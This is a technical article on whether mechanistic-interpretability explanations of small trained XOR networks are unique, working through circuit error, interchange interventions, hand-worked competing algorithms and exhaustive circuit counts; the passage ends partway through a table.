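# Exhaustive enumeration of competing circuits and algorithms in small trained networks

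## Circuits, algorithms and the tests they must pass

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs by finding a simple algorithm and the parts of the network that carry it out. A few studies examine whether such an explanation is unique. They use networks so small that a computer can list and test every candidate, and they find that many different candidates usually pass.

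In the central study, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained miniature networks on logic gates such as XOR. They split an explanation into the algorithm a network computes and the algorithm's location in the network, and found that neither was unique. Several subnetworks reproduced the same behaviour, a single subnetwork had several interpretations, several algorithms fitted one network, and one algorithm fitted several parts of it. Researchers now use this result as a starting point for work on language models, as in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026).

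### Small networks and logic gates

The networks are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which arrange their neurons in layers. Each neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through an activation function, such as one that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The result is the neuron's activation. The shorthand (2, k, k, 1) describes a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of k neurons each, and one output. With k = 3, the network has 6 + 9 + 3 = 18 connections.

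A logic gate turns two binary inputs into one binary output. Six gates matter here:

| x₁ | x₂ | AND | OR | NAND | NOR | XOR | Implication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A single neuron can compute five of the six functions. *Paper Spotlight* (2025), a blog post about the study by Méloux and colleagues, shows how to compute two of them. With a steep activation function, a neuron outputs nearly 1 when its sum is positive and nearly 0 when it is negative. It therefore computes OR if the sum is x₁ + x₂ − 1/2 and AND if the sum is x₁ + x₂ − 3/2. Reversing all the signs in these sums gives NOR and NAND.

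XOR is the exception, because a single neuron cannot compute it. Suppose a neuron with weights w₁ and w₂ and bias c could. To output 1 on (0,1) and (1,0), it would need w₂ + c > 0 and w₁ + c > 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c > 0. To output 0 on (0,0) and (1,1), it would need c ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + c ≤ 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c ≤ 0, a contradiction. *The XOR Problem*, a chapter of a university course, describes XOR as the simplest Boolean function that a single-layer perceptron cannot compute, and shows that adding one hidden layer is enough to compute it. One hidden neuron can compute OR and another NAND, and the output neuron then takes the AND of the two.

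This is also why XOR suits a study of explanations. A network that computes XOR must use an intermediate step, so one can ask what that step is and which neurons perform it, whereas a network that computes AND may do so in one step, which leaves little to explain. The definitions that follow use the three-neuron network just described (OR, NAND, then AND) as an example.

### Circuits and circuit error

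The word "circuit" comes from work on larger models. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) treats a model as a graph, with components as nodes and their interactions as edges, and defines a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. An exhaustive search needs a definition that doesn't require judging responsibility in advance, so here a circuit is any subset of a network's neurons and connections that contains a path from inputs to output. A test then determines whether the circuit reproduces the behaviour.

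Running a circuit alone requires removing everything outside it or replacing its activations, a step called ablation. Méloux and colleagues remove the excluded neurons and connections, so that nothing flows through them. Wang and colleagues point out that deleting a component amounts to setting its output to 0, which is an arbitrary value because later components may rely on its average activation as a kind of hidden bias. They found that zeros gave noisy results in GPT-2 small, an early language model, and used average activations instead. The choice of ablation can decide whether a search succeeds. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues tested their search method on two tiny transformers built to run a known algorithm. The method did poorly when they replaced activations with values from other inputs, but recovered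 the circuit perfectly when they used zeros. Whether a circuit works therefore depends partly on the ablation, and any count of working circuits holds only for the kind of ablation used.

Circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit, run alone, gives a different answer from the full network. For a network M, a circuit C and a set D of test inputs,

$$\text{circuit error}(C)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\mathbf{1}\big[C(x)\neq M(x)\big]$$

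where the bracket counts 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they agree. A circuit with zero error is a perfect circuit. Take the example network and remove its NAND neuron. The output neuron now receives only the OR signal, which is at most 1 and never reaches the threshold of 3/2, so the circuit outputs 0 on every input. The full network outputs 1 on two of the four inputs, and the circuit error is therefore 2/4, or 0.5.

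This measure is coarse because it compares final answers after rounding them to 0 or 1, and with four inputs it can take only five values. Two circuits can both score perfectly even if everything they compute before the output is different.

### Reading an algorithm from the activations

A perfect circuit gives the "where" of an explanation, and a candidate algorithm gives the "what". The algorithm is a logic formula with named intermediate steps that computes the same gate as the network. For XOR, one candidate computes A = OR(x₁, x₂) and B = NAND(x₁, x₂), then outputs AND(A, B).

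Connecting the formula to the network takes a mapping, which is a rule that reads the activations of chosen neurons as values of the algorithm's variables. In the example, the rule might read the first hidden neuron as A, with any activation above 0.5 standing for 1 and anything below for 0. Without some constraint a mapping could be arbitrary, so Méloux and colleagues require it to be consistent. Write τ for the mapping, f for the operation that a neuron performs on the activations h that reach it, and g for the gate that the explanation assigns to that neuron. The mapping is consistent if, on every input,

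$$\tau\big(f(h)\big)=g\big(\tau(h)\big)$$

The value the researcher reads from the network's computed result (left) must equal the value the researcher gets by reading the incoming activations and then applying the gate (right).

Suppose someone correctly labels the two hidden neurons OR and NAND, but wrongly labels the output neuron OR. On the input (0,0), the hidden neurons read as 0 and 1. Applying OR to these values gives 1, but the network's actual output is 0, so the label fails the test. The label AND passes because it matches the network's output on all four inputs. An interpretation of a circuit assigns a gate to every neuron and passes this test at every neuron.

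These definitions belong to the first of two search strategies, circuit-first search, which Méloux and colleagues call "where-then-what". It finds the circuits that reproduce the behaviour, then interprets them. Its two tests are circuit error and consistency. The second strategy, algorithm-first search or "what-then-where", starts with a list of candidate algorithms and looks for each one in the network's activations. It relies on a different and more demanding kind of test.

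### Interchange interventions

If a neuron holds the value of A, changing its activation should have the same effect on the network's output as changing A has on the formula's output. To test this with an interchange intervention, a researcher runs the network on one input, the base, while setting some activations to the values they take on another input, the source. The researcher then makes the matching substitution in the algorithm and compares the two outputs.

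In the XOR example, suppose the base is (0,0), the source is (0,1), and the intervention is on A. In the algorithm, A takes its source value of 1 and B keeps its base value of 1, so the output changes from 0 to 1. In the network, the first hidden neuron takes its activation from (0,1) and the second keeps its activation from (0,0). The output changes to 1, matching the algorithm.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such interventions on which network and algorithm give the same output. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, set out the measure that Méloux and colleagues adopt under the name "intervention interchange accuracy". For an algorithm A with a variable V, and a network M in which the mapping places V in a set of neurons N,

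$$\mathrm{IIA}(V)=\frac{1}{|D|^{2}}\sum_{b\in D}\sum_{s\in D}\mathbf{1}\big[A_{V\leftarrow V(s)}(b)=M_{N\leftarrow N(s)}(b)\big]$$

Here b is the base, s is the source, and the arrow marks the substitution. The formula scores one variable at a time. A two-input gate has four possible inputs, so each variable has 4 × 4 = 16 ordered base–source pairs, few enough to run them all. For larger models, researchers usually have to sample pairs.

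A network can give the right answer on every input and still fail an intervention test of whether it implements a given algorithm. Geiger and colleagues construct a small network for AND in which each of two internal neurons is meant to hold one input but also mixes in a little of the other. The first computes 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂, the second computes 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂, and the network outputs "true" when their sum exceeds 1. This gives the right answer on all four inputs. Suppose the network runs on the base input (0,1), with its first neuron set to the value it takes on the source input (1,0). The neurons then hold 0.45 and 0.5, which sum to 0.95, so the network outputs "false". The algorithm, with x₁ taken from the source and x₂ from the base, computes AND(1,1), which is true. Six of the 32 possible interventions on the two variables fail in this way, for an accuracy of 81.25%. One training step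 on the intervened output raised the accuracy to 100% without changing the network's ordinary answers.

The values in the failed intervention, 0.45 and 0.5, never occur together on any real input. A reachable state is a combination of neuron values that occurs on some input without intervention. Interchange interventions can push a network outside its reachable states, which is much of the reason IIA is stricter than checking the network's output on each input.

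The test is less strict than the figure of 16 might suggest, because only six of the 16 pairs change the value of an OR variable. The variable is 1 on three inputs and 0 on the fourth, so the substitution leaves its value unchanged in 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10 pairs. Four of those ten use the same input as base and source, so they change nothing in the network. The other six can still expose a fault, because they check whether two activations that count as the same value are interchangeable.

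### Identifiability and incompatible explanations

Méloux and colleagues take the term "identifiability" from statistics. A statistical model is identifiable if different values of its parameters always produce different distributions of observable data, so that unlimited data would single out the true values. If the data depend on two parameters only through their sum, the values 2 and 3 fit exactly as well as 1 and 4, however much data is collected. In interpretability, the explanation takes the place of the parameters and the tests take the place of the data. An explanation is identifiable if exactly one candidate satisfies the chosen tests. When several do, measuring more carefully may not separate them, because each may already have a perfect score.

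Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible when they account for the same behaviour under the same rules but name different algorithms or different locations. Two researchers disagree about the algorithm if one holds that a network computes XOR as the AND of OR and NAND, and the other that it computes XOR as the OR of two different intermediate steps. The definition also covers researchers who agree on the formula and disagree only about which neuron holds the OR signal. If two neurons carry that signal, both researchers may be right. Differences in location alone could account for most of a large count of incompatible explanations, so it matters how many of the explanations differ in algorithm and how many only in location.

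### Why a complete list matters

Méloux and colleagues argue that researchers implicitly assume explanations are unique, and that this assumption also reflects a human preference for a single coherent account. As part of their evidence, they collect phrases from published work that refer to "the circuit" for a task, as if there could be only one. Wang and colleagues write that they set out "to discover the circuit" for a task in which GPT-2 small must complete a sentence with the right name.

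The definite article alone is weak evidence. The same paper has "a circuit" in its title, and it reports backup components that take over when the researchers disable the usual ones, which hardly describes a single mechanism. Firmer evidence comes from how researchers describe and score their methods. Geiger and colleagues write that their kind of analysis "determines how it *does*, in fact, achieve its behavior", which is hard to reconcile with two different algorithms passing the same analysis. Conmy and colleagues grade automated search methods partly by comparison with "canonical" circuits from earlier papers, and count any connection outside the canonical circuit as a false positive. A method that found a second, equally good circuit would therefore score lower. Conmy and colleagues call such metrics imperfect and add others that do not depend on earlier work. *All Circuits Lead to Rome*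 (2026) described the belief in a unique or nearly unique circuit for each task as a "prevailing assumption".

The usual search methods cannot test that assumption, because they return only one answer. ACDC, the algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, starts with the whole network and works back from the output. At each connection, it measures how much removing that connection changes the model's predictions, and removes it permanently if the additional change is below a threshold. For one task in GPT-2 small, it kept 68 of about 32,000 connections. Such a result shows that a small circuit exists, but not whether a different set of 68 connections would have done as well. Each decision also depends on which connections the algorithm has already removed, so the result can depend on the order of the search, as the researchers found in one case.

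Running such a method many times may find a second circuit, which would show that the first is not unique, but failing to find one would not prove that it is. Only a complete list can show how many candidates pass. For the (2, 3, 3, 1) network, keeping or dropping each of the 18 connections gives 2¹⁸ = 262,144 combinations, few enough for an ordinary computer to check. The same calculation for the 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small gives a number more than 9,600 digits long. Even for the small network, the list is complete only under a given set of rules about which gates an algorithm may use, how a mapping may turn activations into 0 and 1, and whether a variable may occupy more than one neuron.

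## Two algorithms in one XOR network, worked by hand

In one small XOR network, two algorithms both pass every interchange intervention, and the choice of permitted mappings can then rule out one of them. The network comes from *Paper Spotlight*, which sets the weights by hand instead of training them. The example therefore proves that such a network exists, but enumeration is needed to find out how often training produces one.

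### The network and its activations

The network has two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output:

$$h_1=\sigma(x_1-\tfrac12),\quad h_2=\sigma(x_2-\tfrac12),\quad h_3=\sigma(x_1+x_2-\tfrac32),\quad y=\sigma(h_1+h_2-2h_3-\tfrac12)$$

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−25z)). This sigmoid is so steep that its value is within four millionths of 0 or 1 when z is at least 1/2 away from zero, so the activations below count as exactly 0 or 1. The neurons h₁ and h₂ copy the inputs, and h₃ computes their AND. The network outputs 1 when the weighted sum s = h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃ exceeds 1/2.

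| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | s | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

On (1,1) the AND neuron subtracts 2 and cancels the two copies, which is what makes the function XOR and not OR.

### What Alice and Bob each find

*Paper Spotlight* gives the network to two imaginary students, Alice and Bob, and asks each for the algorithm. Alice subtracts h₃ from each of the copies:

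$$a_1=h_1-h_3=x_1\text{ AND NOT }x_2,\qquad a_2=h_2-h_3=x_2\text{ AND NOT }x_1$$

Since s = a₁ + a₂, the output neuron computes σ(a₁ + a₂ − 1/2), which is OR. Alice concludes that the network checks for "x₁ but not x₂" and for "x₂ but not x₁", and outputs 1 if either holds.

Bob groups the same terms differently:

$$b_1=1-h_3=\text{NAND}(x_1,x_2),\qquad b_2=h_1+h_2-h_3=\text{OR}(x_1,x_2)$$

Now s = b₁ + b₂ − 1, so the output neuron computes σ(b₁ + b₂ − 3/2), which is AND. Bob's algorithm is the example used in the definitions above.

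| Input | a₁ | a₂ | OR(a₁, a₂) | b₁ | b₂ | AND(b₁, b₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0,1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1,1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Alice's and Bob's algorithms are different, not one algorithm in two notations. Swapping the labels 0 and 1 on Alice's variables doesn't turn them into Bob's, and the two algorithms discard different information before the last step. Alice's variables take the same values on (0,0) and (1,1), so they don't distinguish "both off" from "both on". Bob's take the same values on (0,1) and (1,0), so they don't show which input was on.

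The four hidden states don't lie in a common plane, so every function of the two inputs equals a weighted sum of h₁, h₂ and h₃ plus a constant. For example, NOR is 1 − h₁ − h₂ + h₃. Both students can therefore read their variables from the hidden layer, but so could someone who proposed any other gate, so this isn't evidence for either student's interpretation. Only an intervention could count against an interpretation.

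### Interchange interventions on both readings

*Paper Spotlight* goes no further than the algebra. The intervention checks in the rest of this section are original to this report, except those credited to a named source.

Intervening on a variable that spans several neurons requires a decision about what stays fixed. The hidden layer holds three numbers and each student names only two, so each needs a third quantity to complete the description. Let Alice hold h₃ fixed. After an intervention, h₁ is then a₁ + h₃ and h₂ is a₂ + h₃. Let Bob hold the difference h₁ − h₂ fixed. After an intervention, h₃ is 1 − b₁, and h₁ + h₂ is b₂ + h₃. Some sample interventions:

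| Variable replaced | Base | Source | (h₁, h₂, h₃) afterwards | s | Network | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (0,0) | (1,0) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | OR(1,0) = 1 |
| a₁ | (0,1) | (1,0) | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | OR(1,1) = 1 |
| a₁ | (1,1) | (1,0) | (2, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 | OR(1,0) = 1 |
| b₂ | (0,0) | (0,1) | (½, ½, 0) | 1 | 1 | AND(1,1) = 1 |
| b₁ | (0,0) | (1,1) | (½, ½, 1) | −1 | 0 | AND(0,0) = 0 |

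All five agree, and there is no need to run the rest. For Alice, s always equals a₁ + a₂, and each variable is 0 or 1 after any interchange, so s exceeds 1/2 exactly when at least one of them is 1, which is the definition of OR. For Bob, s always equals b₁ + b₂ − 1, which exceeds 1/2 exactly when both variables are 1. Each variable therefore passes all 16 of its base–source pairs, and both readings have an IIA of 1. Both succeed because the output depends only on the sum of the two variables, which can be split in both ways.

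Only the first row of the table ends in a reachable state. The third row includes an activation of 2, which no sigmoid neuron can produce. This kind of test usually produces unreachable states. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that swapping single coordinates between natural activations eventually produces an activation outside the natural set, unless that set is a box aligned with the axes. The four hidden states here are four of a cube's eight corners, so they don't form a box.

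Whether this matters depends on what the next layer does with the state. Grant and colleagues call a divergence harmless to a layer's computation when it lies in the null space of the layer's weights, meaning that the weights map it to zero. The state (2,1,1) differs from the reachable state (1,0,0) by (1,1,1), and the output weights 1, 1 and −2 map that difference to 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so the output neuron receives the same sum from both states. But the state (1,1,0) gives s = 2, which no input produces. It is harmless only because the rounded output depends on which side of 1/2 the sum falls. Grant and colleagues add that a divergence that is harmless for the layer as a whole can still mislead about one of its parts. In the state (2,1,1), for example, h₁ contributes 2 to the sum, which it never does in normal operation.

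The unreachable states also help identify the gates. On real inputs a₁ and a₂ are never both 1, so ordinary behaviour can't show whether Alice's last gate is OR or XOR. The intervention that produces (1,1,0) shows that it is OR. The last row of the table similarly distinguishes Bob's AND from a gate that outputs 1 whenever its two inputs are equal.

The ambiguity depends on the third neuron. If a network had only two hidden neurons, one for each of Alice's variables, its hidden layer would be in the same state on (0,0) and (1,1). Bob's NAND has different values on those inputs, so no mapping from that layer could recover his algorithm. A hidden layer with only OR and NAND is in the same state on (0,1) and (1,0), so no mapping from it can recover Alice's algorithm, for the same reason. The three-neuron layer has a different state for each of the four inputs, so mappings from it can recover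 either algorithm.

### Giving each variable its own neurons

So far, Alice and Bob could use the same neuron in both of their variables. Suppose each variable must now have a separate group of hidden neurons.

Bob's algorithm still passes, with an IIA of 1. He reads OR from the group {h₁, h₂} and NAND from {h₃}, where an activation of 1 means that NAND is 0. If h₃ is 1, then s is at most 0 and the network outputs 0, whatever h₁ and h₂ are. If h₃ is 0, then s is h₁ + h₂ and the network outputs their OR. These two cases cover all eight ways of setting the three neurons to 0 or 1, so the output always equals the AND of Bob's two variables.

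Alice's algorithm fails. Her a₁ is 1 only on the input (1,0). h₁ has the same activation on (1,0) as on (1,1), while h₂ and h₃ each have the same activation on (1,0) as on (0,0). No single neuron determines a₁, so it needs at least two, either {h₁, h₂} or {h₁, h₃}. By symmetry a₂ also needs at least two, so the algorithm needs at least four neurons, but the layer has only three.

If a₁ is in {h₁, h₃} and a₂ is in {h₂}, intervening on a₂ with base (0,0) and source (1,1) copies h₂ from the source run into the base run. This sets h₂ to 1, and the network outputs 1. But a₂ is 0 on the source, so Alice's algorithm outputs OR(0,0) = 0, and the intervention fails. Of the twelve ways to assign her two variables to separate groups of neurons, the best fail six of the 32 interventions, for an IIA of 81.25%.

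Both algorithms therefore pass the same test on the same network and inputs if variables may share neurons, but only one passes if they may not. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) formally defines this distinction. In a constructive abstraction, each variable of the algorithm has its own set of neurons. In a distributed abstraction, an invertible function first converts each layer's activations into new coordinates, and each variable has its own set of these coordinates. For interventions built from real inputs, Bob's algorithm meets both definitions and Alice's meets only the distributed one.

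The stricter definition can reject an algorithm for no good reason. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) built a network for AND whose two hidden neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees: h₁ is about 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ is about 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂. The network outputs "true" when their sum exceeds 1.8, which is correct on all four inputs. If we run the network on base (0,1) but replace h₁ with its value from source (1,1), the neurons hold 0.60 and 0.94. Their sum is below 1.8, so the network outputs "false", although AND(1,1) is true. Rotating the coordinates back by 20 degrees recovers the two inputs exactly, and every intervention then succeeds. Geiger and colleagues conclude that the failure was spurious, because it came from an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

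Allowing any invertible function makes the criterion too permissive. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under a few assumptions, every algorithm for a task is a distributed abstraction of every network that solves it. The main assumption is that no hidden layer merges two inputs, which the three-neuron XOR network satisfies and the two-neuron networks above violate. The others are that the possible inputs are countable, that every layer can produce every output, and that the network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the variables. Sutter and colleagues also trained a three-layer MLP that takes two pairs of vectors and judges whether the vectors match in both pairs or in neither. The IIA of two plausible algorithms fell substantially in the third layer with rotations, but was nearly perfect in every layer with a flexible nonlinear map. Such maps reached an IIA above 80% even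 on an untrained network. The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that it works on inputs outside the data used to fit it.

Rotations and other linear maps are the usual compromise, and Alice's reading needs nothing stronger, but they can mislead too. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding one neuron to a language model that records whether a sentence's subject is masculine or feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. But a linear map can define a variable halfway between this neuron and the direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Swapping that variable changes the verb, as if the model chose "is" or "are" by gender. Sutter and colleagues found such features in real models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, and concluded that a high IIA is necessary but not sufficient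 for a faithful explanation.

Alice's variables are not as suspect as that, since all three hidden neurons feed the output, but there is a resemblance. She reads a₁ from h₁ and h₃, while her intervention holds h₃ fixed and changes only h₁. In his version with separate neurons, Bob reads each variable from the same neurons he changes. This is only a modest reason to prefer his interpretation, because the AND network shows that a good variable can be spread over several neurons.

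### Two pathways that do the same job

Alice and Bob disagree about the algorithm, but disagreement about location can arise in an even simpler system. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on treating explanations as statistical inferences, works through an example in an appendix. The system has one binary input X, which is 1 with probability p, where 0 < p < 1. Two internal nodes copy it, A = X and B = X, and the output is Y = A OR B. The candidate circuits are {A}, {B}, {A, B} and the empty set, and running a circuit alone means fixing every node outside it at 0.

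The output is A when B is fixed at 0, and B when A is fixed at 0. Both equal X, so each pathway alone is a perfect circuit. The pair is also a perfect circuit. Only the empty circuit fails, because it always outputs 0 and is wrong with probability p. Three candidates therefore tie at zero error and the task is not identifiable, as the first proposition in the appendix states.

Preferring the smallest circuit eliminates {A, B} but leaves {A} and {B} tied. The second proposition shows that no refinement of this preference can break the tie if it treats the two nodes alike, because swapping A and B leaves the system unchanged and turns one circuit into the other. Minimality also discards the only candidate that includes both pathways, which is awkward if the aim is to describe the mechanism.

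Interventions on single nodes distinguish between the tied circuits. The table compares the full system with each circuit. An intervention on a node outside the circuit has no effect on the circuit's output, because that node stays at 0.

| Intervention | Full system | {A} | {B} | {A, B} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | X | X | X | X |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | **X** | 1 |
| Set A to 0 | X | **0** | X | X |
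| Set B to 1 | 1 | **X** | 1 | 1 |
| Set B to 0 | X | X | **0** | X |

The bold entries are errors. Setting A to 1 makes the full system output 1 on every input, while {B} still outputs X and is therefore wrong whenever X is 0, which happens with probability 1 − p. The circuit {A} fails in the same way when B is set to 1. According to the third proposition, once these interventions have any weight in the test, {A, B} is the only candidate with zero error and the task becomes identifiable. Setting A to 1 is an interchange intervention because it gives A the value it would have on the source input X = 1.

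The appendix adds that if at least one candidate answers every query exactly, adding queries can shrink the set of perfect candidates but never enlarge it. This doesn't guarantee that the set will shrink to one. In this example, the useful interventions were known in advance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats finding useful interventions as an open problem in large networks, where a backup pathway may operate only in some contexts.

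The remedy works here because {A} and {B} predict different results for the same intervention, such as setting A to 1. IIA gives Alice and Bob no such common test, because it scores each student using interventions on that student's own variables. Setting the three hidden neurons directly to each combination of 0 and 1 does give them one. Each student then reads their variables, counting anything above 1/2 as 1, and predicts the output. If h₃ is 1, neither of Alice's differences is above 0 and Bob's NAND is 0, so both predict 0. If h₃ is 0, both predict the OR of h₁ and h₂. Both students' predictions are correct for all eight combinations.

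Alice's and Bob's predictions differ at some fractional settings, but neither is consistently right. At (0.3, 0.3, 0) the network outputs 1, which only Bob predicts. At (0.5, 0.5, 0.4) it outputs 0, which only Alice predicts.

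## Searching every circuit first, then interpreting it

Circuit-first search lists every circuit in a trained network, keeps those that reproduce the network's output, and then lists every way to read their neurons as logic gates. In networks trained on XOR, Méloux and colleagues found dozens of circuits and tens of thousands of interpretations. The number of truly different interpretations may be smaller, and it can be counted exactly for one small circuit.

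### The procedure

The search has two stages. The first three steps below find circuits, and the rest interpret them.

1. List every circuit in the network.
2. Run each circuit as a standalone network on the test inputs, with everything outside it removed.
3. Keep the circuits with zero circuit error.
4. In each perfect circuit, start with the first hidden layer and work towards the output. When the search reaches a neuron, the neurons that feed it already have readings of 0 or 1. Record the neuron's activation for each combination of incoming readings.
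5. Find every threshold that separates these activations into a high group and a low group without splitting any combination between the two. For each threshold, list every logic gate that gives 1 for the high group and 0 for the low group.
6. If no threshold works, abandon this line of interpretation. If several thresholds or gates fit, branch and continue with each of them separately.
7. Count every branch that reaches the output as one interpretation.

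Because the choices at successive neurons multiply, a few options at each neuron can produce hundreds of interpretations for one circuit.

Two conventions reduce the number of interpretations counted. First, the higher group of activations always counts as 1, so swapping the labels 0 and 1 does not create a new interpretation. Without this rule, a circuit with four hidden neurons would have 2⁴ = 16 versions of each interpretation. Second, each gate must occupy exactly one neuron. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes interpretations in which a gate is spread over several neurons.

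### A search by hand

The three-neuron network from *Paper Spotlight*, in which Alice and Bob found different algorithms, is small enough to search without a computer. The search below is original to this report. The neurons h₁ and h₂ copy the two inputs, h₃ computes their AND, and the network outputs 1 when h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃ exceeds 1/2. The network has nine connections, so there are 2⁹ = 512 ways to keep or drop them. Two of the nine, from x₂ to h₁ and from x₁ to h₂, have a weight of 0.

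Dropping any of the other seven connections causes an error. If h₃ loses its outgoing connection or either incoming one, the network computes OR and is wrong on (1,1). If h₁ loses its connection to x₁ or to the output, the network outputs 0 on (1,0), and the same happens with h₂ on (0,1). Dropping more connections never makes the network correct again. Four of the 512 combinations therefore pass: the seven working connections, with or without each of the two dead ones. All four do the same arithmetic but count as four perfect circuits.

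The hidden neurons are easy to interpret: two copy the inputs and the third computes their AND. The output neuron is harder because only four of the eight possible combinations of hidden values occur on real inputs: (0,0,0), (0,1,0), (1,0,0) and (1,1,1). Its gate must give 0, 1, 1 and 0 on those four and can do anything on the rest, so 2⁴ = 16 truth tables fit. Setting the hidden neurons directly to the missing combinations would show that the network outputs 1 on (1,1,0) and 0 on the other three, so the gate is "h₁ or h₂, and not h₃". Circuit-first search doesn't make this check, so it would report all 16 truth tables if it accepted any three-input truth table as a gate.

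So even this network, which has one working circuit, produces surplus circuits from dead connections and surplus interpretations from states that never occur.

### The counts for two XOR networks

Méloux and colleagues report complete searches of two trained networks, both of shape (2, 3, 3, 1). One is the paper's main example, and the other is in an appendix.

| | Main example | Appendix example |
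|---|---|---|
| Perfect circuits | 85 | 59 |
| Interpretations per circuit, on average | 535.8 | about 1,936 |
| Interpretations in all | 45,543 | 114,230 |

The appendix network has fewer circuits but 2.5 times as many interpretations, so the number of circuits is a poor guide to the number of interpretations. The paper does not explain how the "25 unique abstractions" in a diagram of the main example relate to the 45,543. The 25 may be the count for a single circuit, or the count after merging duplicates.

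Many of the 262,144 combinations of connections include neurons that lead nowhere. If every neuron in a circuit must lie on a path from an input to the output, 10,647 circuits qualify, and 9,625 of those use both inputs, as any circuit for XOR must. These totals are also original to this report. The 85 perfect circuits are 0.9% of the 9,625, and the 59 are 0.6%.

The test rejects more than 99% of the candidates, but it was unlikely to leave only one. It compares rounded outputs, and XOR has only four distinct inputs. Noise can vary the inputs slightly, but the four correct answers stay the same. Four output bits can form 16 patterns, so the test sorts the 9,625 circuits into at most 16 groups. If those 16 groups were equal in size, each would hold about 600 circuits. The XOR group is much smaller, presumably because a damaged network is more likely to compute something simpler. A finer test,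 such as comparing outputs before rounding, could distinguish more of the circuits.

Another reason to expect more than one perfect circuit is that the full network always matches its own outputs, so it always counts as one. It would be the only one if every connection were indispensable, but training does not favor that. A circuit and a slightly larger circuit that contains it also count as two, even if the extra connection does almost nothing. Keeping only the smaller of two nested circuits would remove some duplicates, but Méloux and colleagues report that sparsity did not single out one explanation in their experiments.

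*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* also searches small MLPs trained on Boolean tasks. It reports that when the task was simpler, networks collapsed to one causal pathway, with "increasingly redundant circuits". A network can therefore have many circuits but only one mechanism, so the counts of 85 and 59 don't reveal how many separate pathways there are.

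### The 24 interpretations of circuit 8

Méloux and colleagues print every interpretation of one circuit in the appendix network. They chose this circuit, number 8, because it has only 24 interpretations, compared with an average of about 1,936. It has two neurons in each hidden layer and ten connections. The neurons in the first hidden layer, labeled P and Q here, each receive both inputs. Those in the second, R and S, each receive P and Q, and the output neuron receives R and S.

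In interpretations 1 to 12, P computes NAND of the inputs and Q computes NOR. The table lists the gates for the remaining neurons.

| Interpretations | R | S | Output gates that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | P implies Q | P or Q | not R; S and not R |
| 3, 4 | P implies Q | P | not R; S and not R |
| 5–8 | P implies Q | P and not Q | R implies S; not R; S; S and not R |
| 9, 10 | not P | P and not Q | S; S and not R |
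| 11, 12 | neither P nor Q | P and not Q | S; S and not R |

Interpretations 13 to 24 repeat the first 12 with P and Q exchanged, so P computes NOR, Q computes NAND, and "P implies Q" becomes "Q implies P".

Méloux and colleagues write that each of the 24 "leads to a different explanation of the network". They translate the first two into formulas as examples. With NAND and NOR standing for those functions of the inputs, interpretation 1 is

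$$\neg(\text{NAND}\rightarrow\text{NOR})$$

and interpretation 2 is

$$\neg\big((\text{NAND}\vee\text{NOR})\rightarrow(\text{NAND}\rightarrow\text{NOR})\big)$$

The second looks like a longer and stranger algorithm. Whether it is a different one depends on what the neurons do on real inputs.

### From 24 to six

One objection to the raw count is that many interpretations give different names to the same behaviour. The calculations on circuit 8 from here on test that objection and are original to this report. They replace each gate with the function of the network's inputs that the neuron computes under that interpretation. In interpretations 1 to 12, P is never 0 when Q is 1, because NOR is 1 only on (0,0), where NAND is also 1. Only three of the four combinations of P and Q are therefore reachable.

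| Input | P | Q | P implies Q | P or Q | P and not Q | not P | neither P nor Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0,1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

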